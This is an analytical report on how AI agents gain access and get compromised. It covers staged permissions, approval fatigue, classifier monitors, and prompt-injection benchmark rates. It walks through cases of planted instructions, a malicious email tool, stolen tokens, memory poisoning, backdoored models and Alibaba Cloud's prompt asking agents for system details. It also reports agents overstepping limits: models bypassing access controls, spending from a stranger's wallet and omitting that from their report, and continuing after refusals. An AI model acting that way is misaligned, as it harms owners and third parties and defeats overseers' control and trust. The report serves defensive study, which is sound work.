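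A track record provides a little information about the first term, the chance of an attack, because it includes any attacks that somebody noticed. That information becomes less reliable as the agent gains access, because attackers prefer valuable targets and access to the mailbox gave strangers a way in that they didn't have at the handbook stage. How much the record shows about the chance that an attack succeeds depends on how many attacks the agent has faced, as in the table.

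An agent's reach doesn't depend on its history. The firm can work it out from the agent's permissions and the paths they create, and it is the factor the firm controls most directly. IMDA likewise ties the risk from an agent's actions to their scope, whether they can be reversed, and how independently the agent works. It suggests that organisations set limits on these early.

A good record also tends to increase reach. Suppose the firm switches to a model that is twice as resistant, so attacks succeed 2.5% of the time. The staff are pleased with it and connect an archive, which brings the total to 200,000 records. The expected loss is now 0.1 × 0.025 × 200,000, or 500 records a year, five times the loss with the weaker model.

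The formula leaves out accidents, such as when an agent erased PocketOS's database though nobody had attacked it. A record of good work is quite useful for predicting accidents. If an agent has deleted files for a year without making a mistake, its employer has some evidence that it won't delete the wrong ones later, as long as its permissions and tasks stay much the same.

### Earning access in steps

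There is a strong case for letting agents earn access gradually. A firm can't fully learn how an agent handles a real mailbox until it lets the agent into one, and granting access in small steps limits the damage if the agent does something unexpected. Accidents are common enough that competence should count. Each step also gives someone a fixed occasion to run tests and refuse further access, which is missing when people add permissions whenever it is convenient. Granting everything on the first day, as the organisation in the procurement scenario did, looks worse, and so does withholding useful access until staff work around the rules.

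The phased deployment that the cyber agencies recommend includes assessing the agent "against evolving threat models", according to their guide, as quoted by the security association ASIS. This assessment covers what an attacker could do next as well as how the agent has performed, so phased deployment, done properly, doesn't rely on the argument that a good record shows an agent is safe.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) limits the role of reputation. An agent whose score is above a threshold could hold standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse. Other tasks would need stricter checks, because a compromised agent still has valid credentials. Reading the customer records would not qualify as routine, since nobody can reverse a leak.

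Whether published schemes test for attacks is another matter. The most detailed promotion rules are in the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), which the industry body developed further in a June paper, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026). It ranks agents like employees. An Intern can only read and report, and promotion to each higher level depends on performance, security checks, business value, a clean incident record and sign-off by named people. These are some of the requirements:

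| Promotion to | What the agent may then do | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Penetration test | Adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | Act after a person approves | 2 weeks | No minimum | No | No |
| Senior | Act within limits, then notify people | 4 weeks | Over 95% | Yes | No |
| Principal | Act alone within its domain | 8 weeks | Over 99% | Yes | Yes |

The promotion tests require hostile input only for the highest level. A penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, could include planted instructions, but the criteria don't require them. The Cloud Security Alliance also calls for controls that detect prompt injection, but a firm can install such a control without finding out how often it fails.

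The gap matters most at the Senior level. A Senior agent can send notifications, start other processes and use credentials, and people hear about it afterwards. Under this scheme, the office assistant became a Senior agent when it began sending mail by itself. It could have qualified for that level with four weeks of accurate drafts and a penetration test that did not cover the mailbox.

The framework's waiting periods are also short for the confidence they are meant to give. By the rule of three, eight weeks without a critical incident can't rule out a rate of one every 19 days. In the Alliance's own example, a healthcare IT team relied on evidence of competence. It promoted its agent from Intern for consistent accuracy and predictable behaviour, and then measured how many of the agent's recommendations people approved.

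Other schemes also concentrate on competence. Weber and Taneja, of the company Pheo, would promote an agent one skill at a time. Each promotion requires a person's authorisation and a correction rate that is both low and lower than it was three review periods earlier. The agent loses the promotion automatically if its work gets worse. Read literally, the rule would bar an agent that never needed correcting, because its rate could not fall. The rule does not require testing the agent against attacks. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, with automatic demotion if, for example, a new model makes the results worse, but its conditions concern whether the agent's claims about its work are correct. Singapore's framework may go further. According to the law firm CMS, it calls for stress tests before deployment that cover robustness as well as task performance. Robustness can include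 handling hostile input, but a tester could also take it to mean coping with typing errors and missing files.

Automatic demotion is a good feature of several of these schemes, but it works only after someone has measured a decline in the quality of an agent's work. An agent can steal data without its work getting any worse.

An obvious fix is to require attack tests before any promotion that gives an agent a way to send data out or a new source of private data. The tests would have to run in a copy of the system with fake records, using the permissions the agent is about to receive, because tests with its old permissions would miss the new paths. To bring the upper bound on an attack's chance of success down to 1%, the agent would have to resist about 300 attacks that differ in more than wording. Testers would have to repeat the tests whenever the agent's model changed, and the bound would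 cover only the kinds of attack they had thought of.

A large company could afford this, but the firm with the office assistant probably couldn't. The firm could rely on its vendor's tests, although the vendor is unlikely to have tested the same combination of mailbox, shared drive, customer records and web access. It would get more for its money by narrowing the assistant's permissions, such as letting it save drafts but not send them. This reduces the loss however well the assistant resists attack.

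## Approval: whether people notice the dangerous request

The firm could let the office assistant keep its permission to send mail but require it to ask the employee before sending each message. She would see the recipient and the attachment, then click "allow" or "deny". How well this protects the customer records depends on how likely she is to deny a message that would send them to a stranger.

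### What a click on "allow" means

Approval is a person's decision to let an agent take one action, while trust concerns the agent as a whole. People can give either without the other. They may let an agent they distrust open a harmless file, or want to read an email before an agent they trust sends it.

Approval is also not informed consent unless the person understands what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let actions run on auto-approve, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

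An approval prompt can also describe an action accurately but omit the fact that makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, and the user can't see from the prompt that the report contains the raw invoices.

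Software can also misjudge what a user has approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the classifier that checks actions in place of a person. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might have asked Claude to clean up a code change without agreeing to overwrite the project's history.

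### Why people stop reading

People respond less to something that keeps recurring, which psychologists call habituation. Security researchers encountered it long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which people accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate without really weighing them, and a 2012 study in which few phone users noticed or understood the permission screens shown when installing an app. Some warnings did work, though. A 2013 study of browser warnings found that their effect depended strongly on their design.

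Research on automation, much of it from aviation, found a related problem, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge pointed out that as a machine does more of the work, its operator loses practice and awareness, and so is least prepared when something goes wrong. Later researchers used the term complacency for the tendency to monitor a reliable system less closely. An agent that works well and asks for approval often encourages both complacency and the habituation that comes from seeing many prompts.

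People who use agents can develop approval fatigue, meaning they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Among the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests were so similar.

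Always clicking "allow" makes some sense, because if 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, it is the right choice 99.9% of the time and saves a lot of effort. Surveys can't establish how often people miss a dangerous request, because people can't reliably report what they didn't notice.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic published a more direct test in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

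The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89.0%. With a sample this large, chance could plausibly move the testers' refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. Some may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood the commands.

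Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a refusal by either the person or the classifier stops the command, the two together catch 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier catches alone and 76 points more than the person catches alone.

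The testers also helped least with the commands that the classifier missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands it blocked but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). If the testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16. Some commands probably looked harmless to both.

The 89.6% figure holds only if every refusal is final, but many systems let a person overrule the software. If the testers could have overruled the classifier and had made the same decisions, only the 137 commands (13.0%) that both they and the classifier caught would have stayed blocked. A warning from the classifier would presumably have made some testers reconsider, so the real figure would be higher. Auto mode allows some overruling, since Claude may ask the user for approval after a block. However, Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration,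 so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results as it made that product the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own at risk, and some may have assumed that a test environment was safe. People might read more carefully when their own customer records are at risk. On the other hand, these testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful.

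A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous request. Anthropic gives no false-alarm figure for the experiment, but the early version of the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff, so its high catch rate didn't come from refusing nearly everything.

Willison accepts that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The commands in the experiment were also clearly dangerous. A thief would try to make the request look ordinary, as in the invoice example, which would make it harder for a person to spot, and possibly for the classifier.

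### What a better prompt can do

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more informative prompts help. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and gave each volunteer one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
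| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Even with the short description, volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. But the volunteers only had to review requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were also coding and saw one unsafe prompt among many safe ones, which is closer to real use.

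More information clearly seems to help. The benefit of arranging it around the combined effect is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows could be anywhere from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

Reviewing 50 prompts carefully, at 33 seconds each, would take nearly 28 minutes, and few people would do that in every session. Better prompts are therefore likely to help only if people see far fewer of them.

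### Prompts and plans

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many click by reflex. But a high approval rate isn't enough by itself to show that, because careful users could have one too. If one prompt in 200 were dangerous and users refused exactly those, they would approve 99.5%. The evidence that people miss dangerous requests comes from the experiment.

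Users evidently can push back, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work. Claude presents a plan once, before there is any work to interrupt, and the plan concerns what the user wants done, which they know about. A permission prompt interrupts the work and often concerns a technical command. These differences probably explain much of the gap between the rejection rates for plans and permission prompts, although users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed design.

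Plan review therefore seems useful for catching misunderstandings, but it is a poor way to catch an attack. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later action. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers nonetheless treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Indirect prompt injection can also happen after the plan is approved. For example, the office assistant might propose to read a supplier's email, look up the order and draft a reply. The employee would be right to approve that plan, because the hostile instructions are in an email that neither of them has read yet.

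She could still use the plan to set limits, such as no attachments and no recipients outside the firm, but they would help only if software held the assistant to them. Otherwise, the plan is just a record of what she expected to happen.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

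This result agrees with the experiment and comes from real work, but the comparison is weaker. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier jobs. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions for more trivial reasons, a smaller share of those flagged would involve serious harm even if auto mode prevented none of it.

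### Rules that people write in advance

Letting people set permissions beforehand can also reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. The agent's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other 7 went beyond the tasks, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

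One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. The third group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

People who wrote their own rules blocked 39.6% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% for those who reviewed every action and 53.9% for those who had help from the model. After statistical adjustment, the gap between the first two groups was 20.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between people who wrote rules and those who had help from the model was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

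The rules did little because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in the rules group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked every overreaching action without interfering with the day's tasks, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

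Yan's design can't explain why people who had written rules then approved more. Perhaps setting a policy made them feel that the system was already protecting them. They rated their sense of control as high, but so did the other two groups, which blocked more.

Yan's model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, but users approved them 46.1% of the time. Model review therefore stopped only about half of the unwanted actions, because it left the final decision to a person.

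Some of those approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but hardly harmful. Participants also spent about 11 minutes on a simulation that included no attacker and none of their own money or messages. The study is therefore better evidence of how people use permission rules than of how often they would stop a theft.

### Supervising by interrupting

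Experienced users also supervise agents by interrupting them. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* describes this as a deliberate change of strategy, not recklessness. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Someone who follows the work as a whole may well notice a problem they would miss in their fiftieth approval prompt.

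Supervision of this kind can work when the problem is visible on the screen. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports that people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, although they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

Problems with no visible sign are much harder to notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made a mistake on purpose. When the mistake caused a check to fail, participants readily noticed it. When the faulty code passed the checks, they fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. They still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failed tasks for which they gave a rating.

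A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed half of the silent mistakes that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a mistake came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest one alarming incident won't keep someone watchful for weeks.

Those participants at least had the faulty code in front of them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had compromised. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. A constant reminder raised this to 20.0%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25.0%. The paper gives two inconsistent sets of group sizes, so the exact differences deserve little weight. The measure was also generous, because it counted people who answered "yes" or "unsure"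 when a survey asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, whereas interrupting a theft would require noticing it while it was happening.

People who oversee an agent may be relying on the agent's own account of its work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who believed an agent's log that listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two. The researchers later built a clearer display and tested it with 12 people, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and were more confident when they missed an error.

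Even someone who notices a problem may not be able to stop the agent. Yan recounts that a safety researcher at Meta told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to follow, while a true approval prompt has other software block the action until a person answers.

Refusing or interrupting one action may not stop the agent from trying another. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still respecting the earlier refusals.

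Suppose the employee watches the office assistant answer a customer's question about a late parcel. It summarizes its work as checking the delivery and writing a reply. If the web request it made to check the delivery also sent the customer's address to an outsider, the summary could be the same, and she would have no reason to interrupt.

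## Compromise: how a trusted agent comes to act for someone else

The customer's address could have got into that web request in several ways. The assistant might have included it by mistake, or tried an unfamiliar tracking site because the courier's own site was down. An outsider might have hidden instructions in an email, or tampered with the tool that makes the requests. The address leaks in all four cases, but the assistant is compromised only in the last two, where the outsider made it, or its access, serve someone other than its user or operator.

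The amount of damage an agent does doesn't determine whether it is compromised. The agent that erased PocketOS's database was not compromised, but an assistant is if a stranger's instructions make it send the stranger even one useless calendar entry.

### Mistakes, overreach and attackers' own agents

An agent can expose data by doing its job badly. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar report from November, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It collected the variables stored on the whole computer instead, and exposed live passwords. The assistant was still trying to do the review, so this was a mistake and not a compromise. But it could lead to one, because anyone who found a working password could use it, even if the assistant never worked for them.

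Agents also sometimes exceed their task without anyone prompting them to, which is usually called overreach. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed four cases from June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Fortune). In one, an internal model got around the access controls that had first blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website.

In another case, a model had to update a cryptocurrency trading app and test it on a practice network. It couldn't get the free tokens it needed, so it paid with a stranger's wallet. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) notes that the tokens had little real-world value, but the model had no authority to spend them. It also left the payment out of its report, according to *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026).

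No outsider directed these models or gained from what they did. They were working on OpenAI's own tasks using methods it had not authorised, but their actions were still an intrusion to whoever runs the government website.

Overreach and compromise also have different causes. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks OpenAI's scoring programs had failed to detect earlier cheating and rewarded it, which made more cheating likely. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct. Better grading could reduce overreach of this kind, but it wouldn't necessarily stop a model from following a stranger's instruction that looked like part of its task. A model that ignored every planted instruction could still take money from a wallet without permission to finish a job.

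An attacker's own agent isn't compromised, however much harm it does, because it does what its owner wants. If a thief's agent emails malicious instructions to an office's AI assistant and the assistant follows them, only the assistant is compromised.

These cases can look much alike in a log, which might show only that an agent opened a file and contacted an unfamiliar address. Telling them apart requires finding out what led the agent to act. In the wallet case, OpenAI could read the model's written reasoning, which included a question about whether it had permission, followed by a justification for making the payment. If instructions were planted, the agent's input should contain outside text calling for the action.

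### Why a model follows a stranger's instructions

Planted instructions are the route most specific to AI agents. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it, such as an email in the case of the office assistant. This requires no password or access to the firm's systems.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the same basic explanation as David C, that trusted instructions and outside data reach the model in one input. Marking the outside data helps only partly, because the marks are part of that input too and the model learned from examples to treat marked text as data. This learned behavior can fail when the text is unlike anything in the training examples, whereas an operating system that denies access to a file will deny it however persuasive the request is.

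Even perfect marking would leave a harder problem, because a useful assistant has to act on some of the instructions it reads. Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to deal with her morning mail. A customer wants a copy of an invoice, and a colleague wants to move a meeting to Thursday. Both requests come from someone other than the user, but she would be annoyed if the assistant ignored them. The assistant therefore has to judge which emailed requests she would want it to carry out, and an attacker will try to write one that seems to be one of these.

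Following an outsider's instruction therefore isn't always a compromise. When the customer asks for his own invoice and the assistant sends it, the assistant is acting for the employee, who delegated that task. It would be acting for the customer if it sent him someone else's invoice because he asked for it by email.

### What memory changes

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a supplier's contact details. An agent may save a planted instruction in these notes, or a false fact that came with it, and use it in a later task. Without the notes, the instruction's effect would normally end with the session, unless the agent read the same email again. By the later task, the saved note looks like information the agent already had. If the notes don't record their sources, neither the model nor a person checking them can easily identify one that came from a stranger.

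Deleting the hostile email would not end the compromise, because the note would remain. The harm could also come weeks after the agent read the email, when nobody would think to connect the two.

Memory also allows a compromise to begin before the agent has the access that makes it useful to an attacker. At step 2 the office assistant could read mail but had no outlet, so a hostile email could not make it send anything. If it saved something from that email, the note would still be there when the firm let it send mail at step 3. This follows from how memory works, and it doesn't show how often it happens.

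The agent's stored notes also become a source of private data that nobody decided to give it. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) cites research in which agents' memories leaked sensitive details about users even though nobody had tampered with the model. An assistant that has worked for one employee for a year may hold a fairly complete picture of her.

### Stolen tokens and hostile tools

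A thief with an agent's OAuth token can bypass the agent, so a model that resists every hostile email does not protect against this attack. Attackers took this route when they stole tokens from Vercel and from Drift, a chat product made by the sales-software company Salesloft.

An attacker who controls one of the agent's tools doesn't need to fool the model either. The best-known case involves postmark-mcp, a package on npm, a public library from which programmers download code. The package let AI assistants send email through a delivery service called Postmark, but Postmark had nothing to do with it. The company says someone published the fake under its name when it had not yet put a tool of this kind on npm.

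Version 1.0.16 of the package added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's own address. Koi, the security company that discovered it, points out that an assistant could not have noticed, since the tool sent the email as requested and reported success. An approval prompt wouldn't have helped much, because it would have shown the right recipient and text.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the clean versions had about two days to earn users' trust. Koi presents the case as a betrayal of trust, saying that 15 versions worked flawlessly and that developers recommended the package to their teams. It also warns that a tool of this kind can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but the dates show a much shorter period in this case.

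Users probably trusted the package mostly because it had the name and code of a real company's tool, and because its developer maintained 31 other packages and, Koi says, used his real name. The case is good evidence that a routine update can make a tool malicious, but weak evidence that attackers wait for a track record to build up first.

The number of victims is also uncertain. Koi offers what it openly calls a guess, that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails were stolen daily. It assumes that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that these represent 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails a day each. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, but some of these must have been of the clean versions, and one firm can download a package many times. Nobody has published a count of the emails that reached the developer.

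*MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry dated 26 September in OSV's public database of software flaws, confirms that the theft began with version 1.0.16, released nine days earlier. According to Koi, the developer deleted the package from npm after the company contacted him, but installed copies would keep copying emails until someone removed them. The case covers two of the four stages in the pattern, compromise and quiet exfiltration. It shows little about how the victims' agents had gained their access, or whether anyone had expanded that access because the agents had done good work.

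The fourth route is to alter a model before its users deploy it. The altered model behaves normally most of the time but leaks data in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Zhang and Pei demonstrated this in experiments.

### Whose good record the attacker uses

Only some routes to compromise involve an agent that earns its owner's trust and then acts against them. The track record that helps the attacker is usually not the agent's own.

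| Route | What the attacker needs | Whose good record helps |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | A way to put text in front of the agent | Nobody's |
| Stolen token | A copy of the token | Nobody's |
| Hostile tool | Control of a tool the agent uses | The tool's, or its supplier's |
| Altered model | Users who deploy the model | The model's, or its publisher's |

A hostile email or a stolen token works as well against an assistant in its first week as against one that has run for a year without incident, provided the two have the same permissions. Both attacks exploit only the access an agent has accumulated. The agent's track record matters indirectly, because it is often the reason the agent has so much access and so little supervision by the time an attacker arrives.

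Attacks that use hostile tools or altered models exploit trust. People install these tools and models, and keep accepting updates, because they have worked so far or have a reputable name. A clean record is especially weak evidence of safety here, because good behaviour at first is part of the attack.

### How often planted instructions work

The US government's early tests of attacks on AI agents are dated, but they help explain the current ones. CAISI published them in January 2025 and had run them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The testers gave an agent an ordinary task, such as handling email, and put an attack in the data it would read. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's task.

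The strongest existing attack against one model succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on tasks not used in developing it. Since the model was the same in both tests, the low figure partly reflected old attacks, and an attack success rate depends on both the model and the attacks used to test it.

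More recent models resist attacks much better. In tests that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic in July 2026, no attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. An attack counted as successful if the model took an irreversible and harmful action, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

Auto mode contributed only a little to Claude's result of zero successful attacks. With all checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. OpenAI's automatic review made a much bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, stopping about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

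The checking software can miss attacks too. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test whether the classifier behind auto mode would catch them. The classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed these attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be lower.

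PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, released the benchmark *FrontierBreach* in November 2026. The company added attacks to a set of professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and modelled them on attacks its staff had discovered in real products. Across the first 21 models tested, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. The rates ranged from 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%.

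Developers also publish their own figures in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The Decoder, citing the system card for Claude Opus 5, reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model. Anthropic says that, among its agent safety tests, Opus 5 improved most at resisting prompt injection.

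TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time, according to an August update to the model's card. Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.05% of the time.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both appear in several of these tests, which makes the differences easier to see:

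| Test | Published by | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, with automatic review | Anthropic | 0% | 5.83% |
| Trajectory Labs, without review | Anthropic | 0.09% (average of latest Claude models) | 19.03% |
| FrontierBreach | PromptArmor | 10.0% | 33.3% |
| 129 browser scenarios | Anthropic | 0% | – |
| Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Anthropic | 2.0% | – |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks | OpenAI | – | 3.77% |

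Trajectory Labs and PromptArmor both found Opus 5 the more resistant of the two models. Their sponsors had opposite interests, since Anthropic was promoting its own product and PromptArmor has more to sell if models look vulnerable, so their agreement makes the ranking fairly believable. The true rate remains unclear, because averaging the reported 0% and 10% would not establish it.

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the gap. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older Claude model. PromptArmor advertises that its attacks succeed against leading models from every provider, so it has an incentive to favour attacks that still work. CAISI's jump from 11% to 81% shows how much the choice of attacks can matter.

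The tasks also differed. Trajectory Labs tested coding agents, some through its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' browser products. PromptArmor used long office tasks and ran every model at medium effort, whereas Trajectory Labs ran the Claude models at high effort and GPT-5.6 Sol at the maximum. It isn't clear how much difference effort makes. OpenAI had also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published, so the 5.83% may already have been out of date.

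A firm's chance of losing data differs from these figures, partly because an attacker can send many emails at almost no cost. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 20 emails, that chance is about 2% if *p* is 0.09%, 54% if *p* is 3.77% and 88% if *p* is 10%.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the last two numbers are probably too high. When CAISI repeated five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, whereas the formula gives nearly 100%. Some attacks presumably failed every time. But a determined attacker would vary the approach and could easily send more than 20 emails.

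### What criminals have done so far

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools to plant instructions for AI agents. This is evidence that somebody expects such attacks to be profitable, but not that any have been, since a tool may never find a buyer or may fail against the models that firms now use.

Benchmarks don't measure real losses. The evidence of actual theft is stronger for attacks that bypass the model, such as the token thefts and postmark-mcp. Those attacks would have worked about equally well against the most resistant model on PromptArmor's list. A firm that chose its assistant by that list alone would have protected itself against the most measured type of attack, which may not be the one that has caused the greatest losses so far.

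### Instructions from an official service

Not everyone who sends instructions to other people's agents is a thief. In December 2026 a developer in China reported that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool, which customers use to manage their cloud services, had begun to return text addressed to his AI agent. As The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) recounts, the text asked the agent to send back details including:

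- the computer's login name and public network address
- the email address attached to the user's code, and the location of the project's code
- the agent's name and model
- the agent's task, its instructions and the tools it could use

The developer noted that his ordinary cloud queries needed none of this. He didn't supply it, and no agent is known to have done so. Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

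The company acknowledged the practice on 2 December. It said its systems had sent the text as a security countermeasure because a user's agent was making requests at a high rate, and that it wanted the details only to separate suspicious traffic from normal use. It promised to stop returning such measures as prompts. That does not explain why the developer could get the same response with a single request, as long as it carried the tool's exact identifier. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

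If an agent had complied, it would have used access its user had given it for other work to collect information for Alibaba Cloud, which was neither its user nor its operator. That would have been a compromise, though a small and perhaps well-meant one, because the definition depends on whom the agent serves, not on malice. No agent is known to have complied, so this is better described as an attempted compromise.

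An agent that supplies a customer number when a service asks for one is serving its user, who wants the query to work. Alibaba Cloud could reply that a customer's agent should expect to identify itself, and that online services collect information about their visitors all the time to detect abuse. But a service normally works from what reaches it in the course of a request, and this one asked the agent to look through the user's computer for things the service had no way to see. It also asked the agent instead of the user. If the tool had shown the user the same list and asked permission, he could have agreed or refused, and there would have been no compromise either way.

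Some requests fall between the customer number and the login name and are harder to classify, such as a request for the name of the agent's model. A reasonable test is whether the user would have accepted the request as part of the task, though two users might well disagree.

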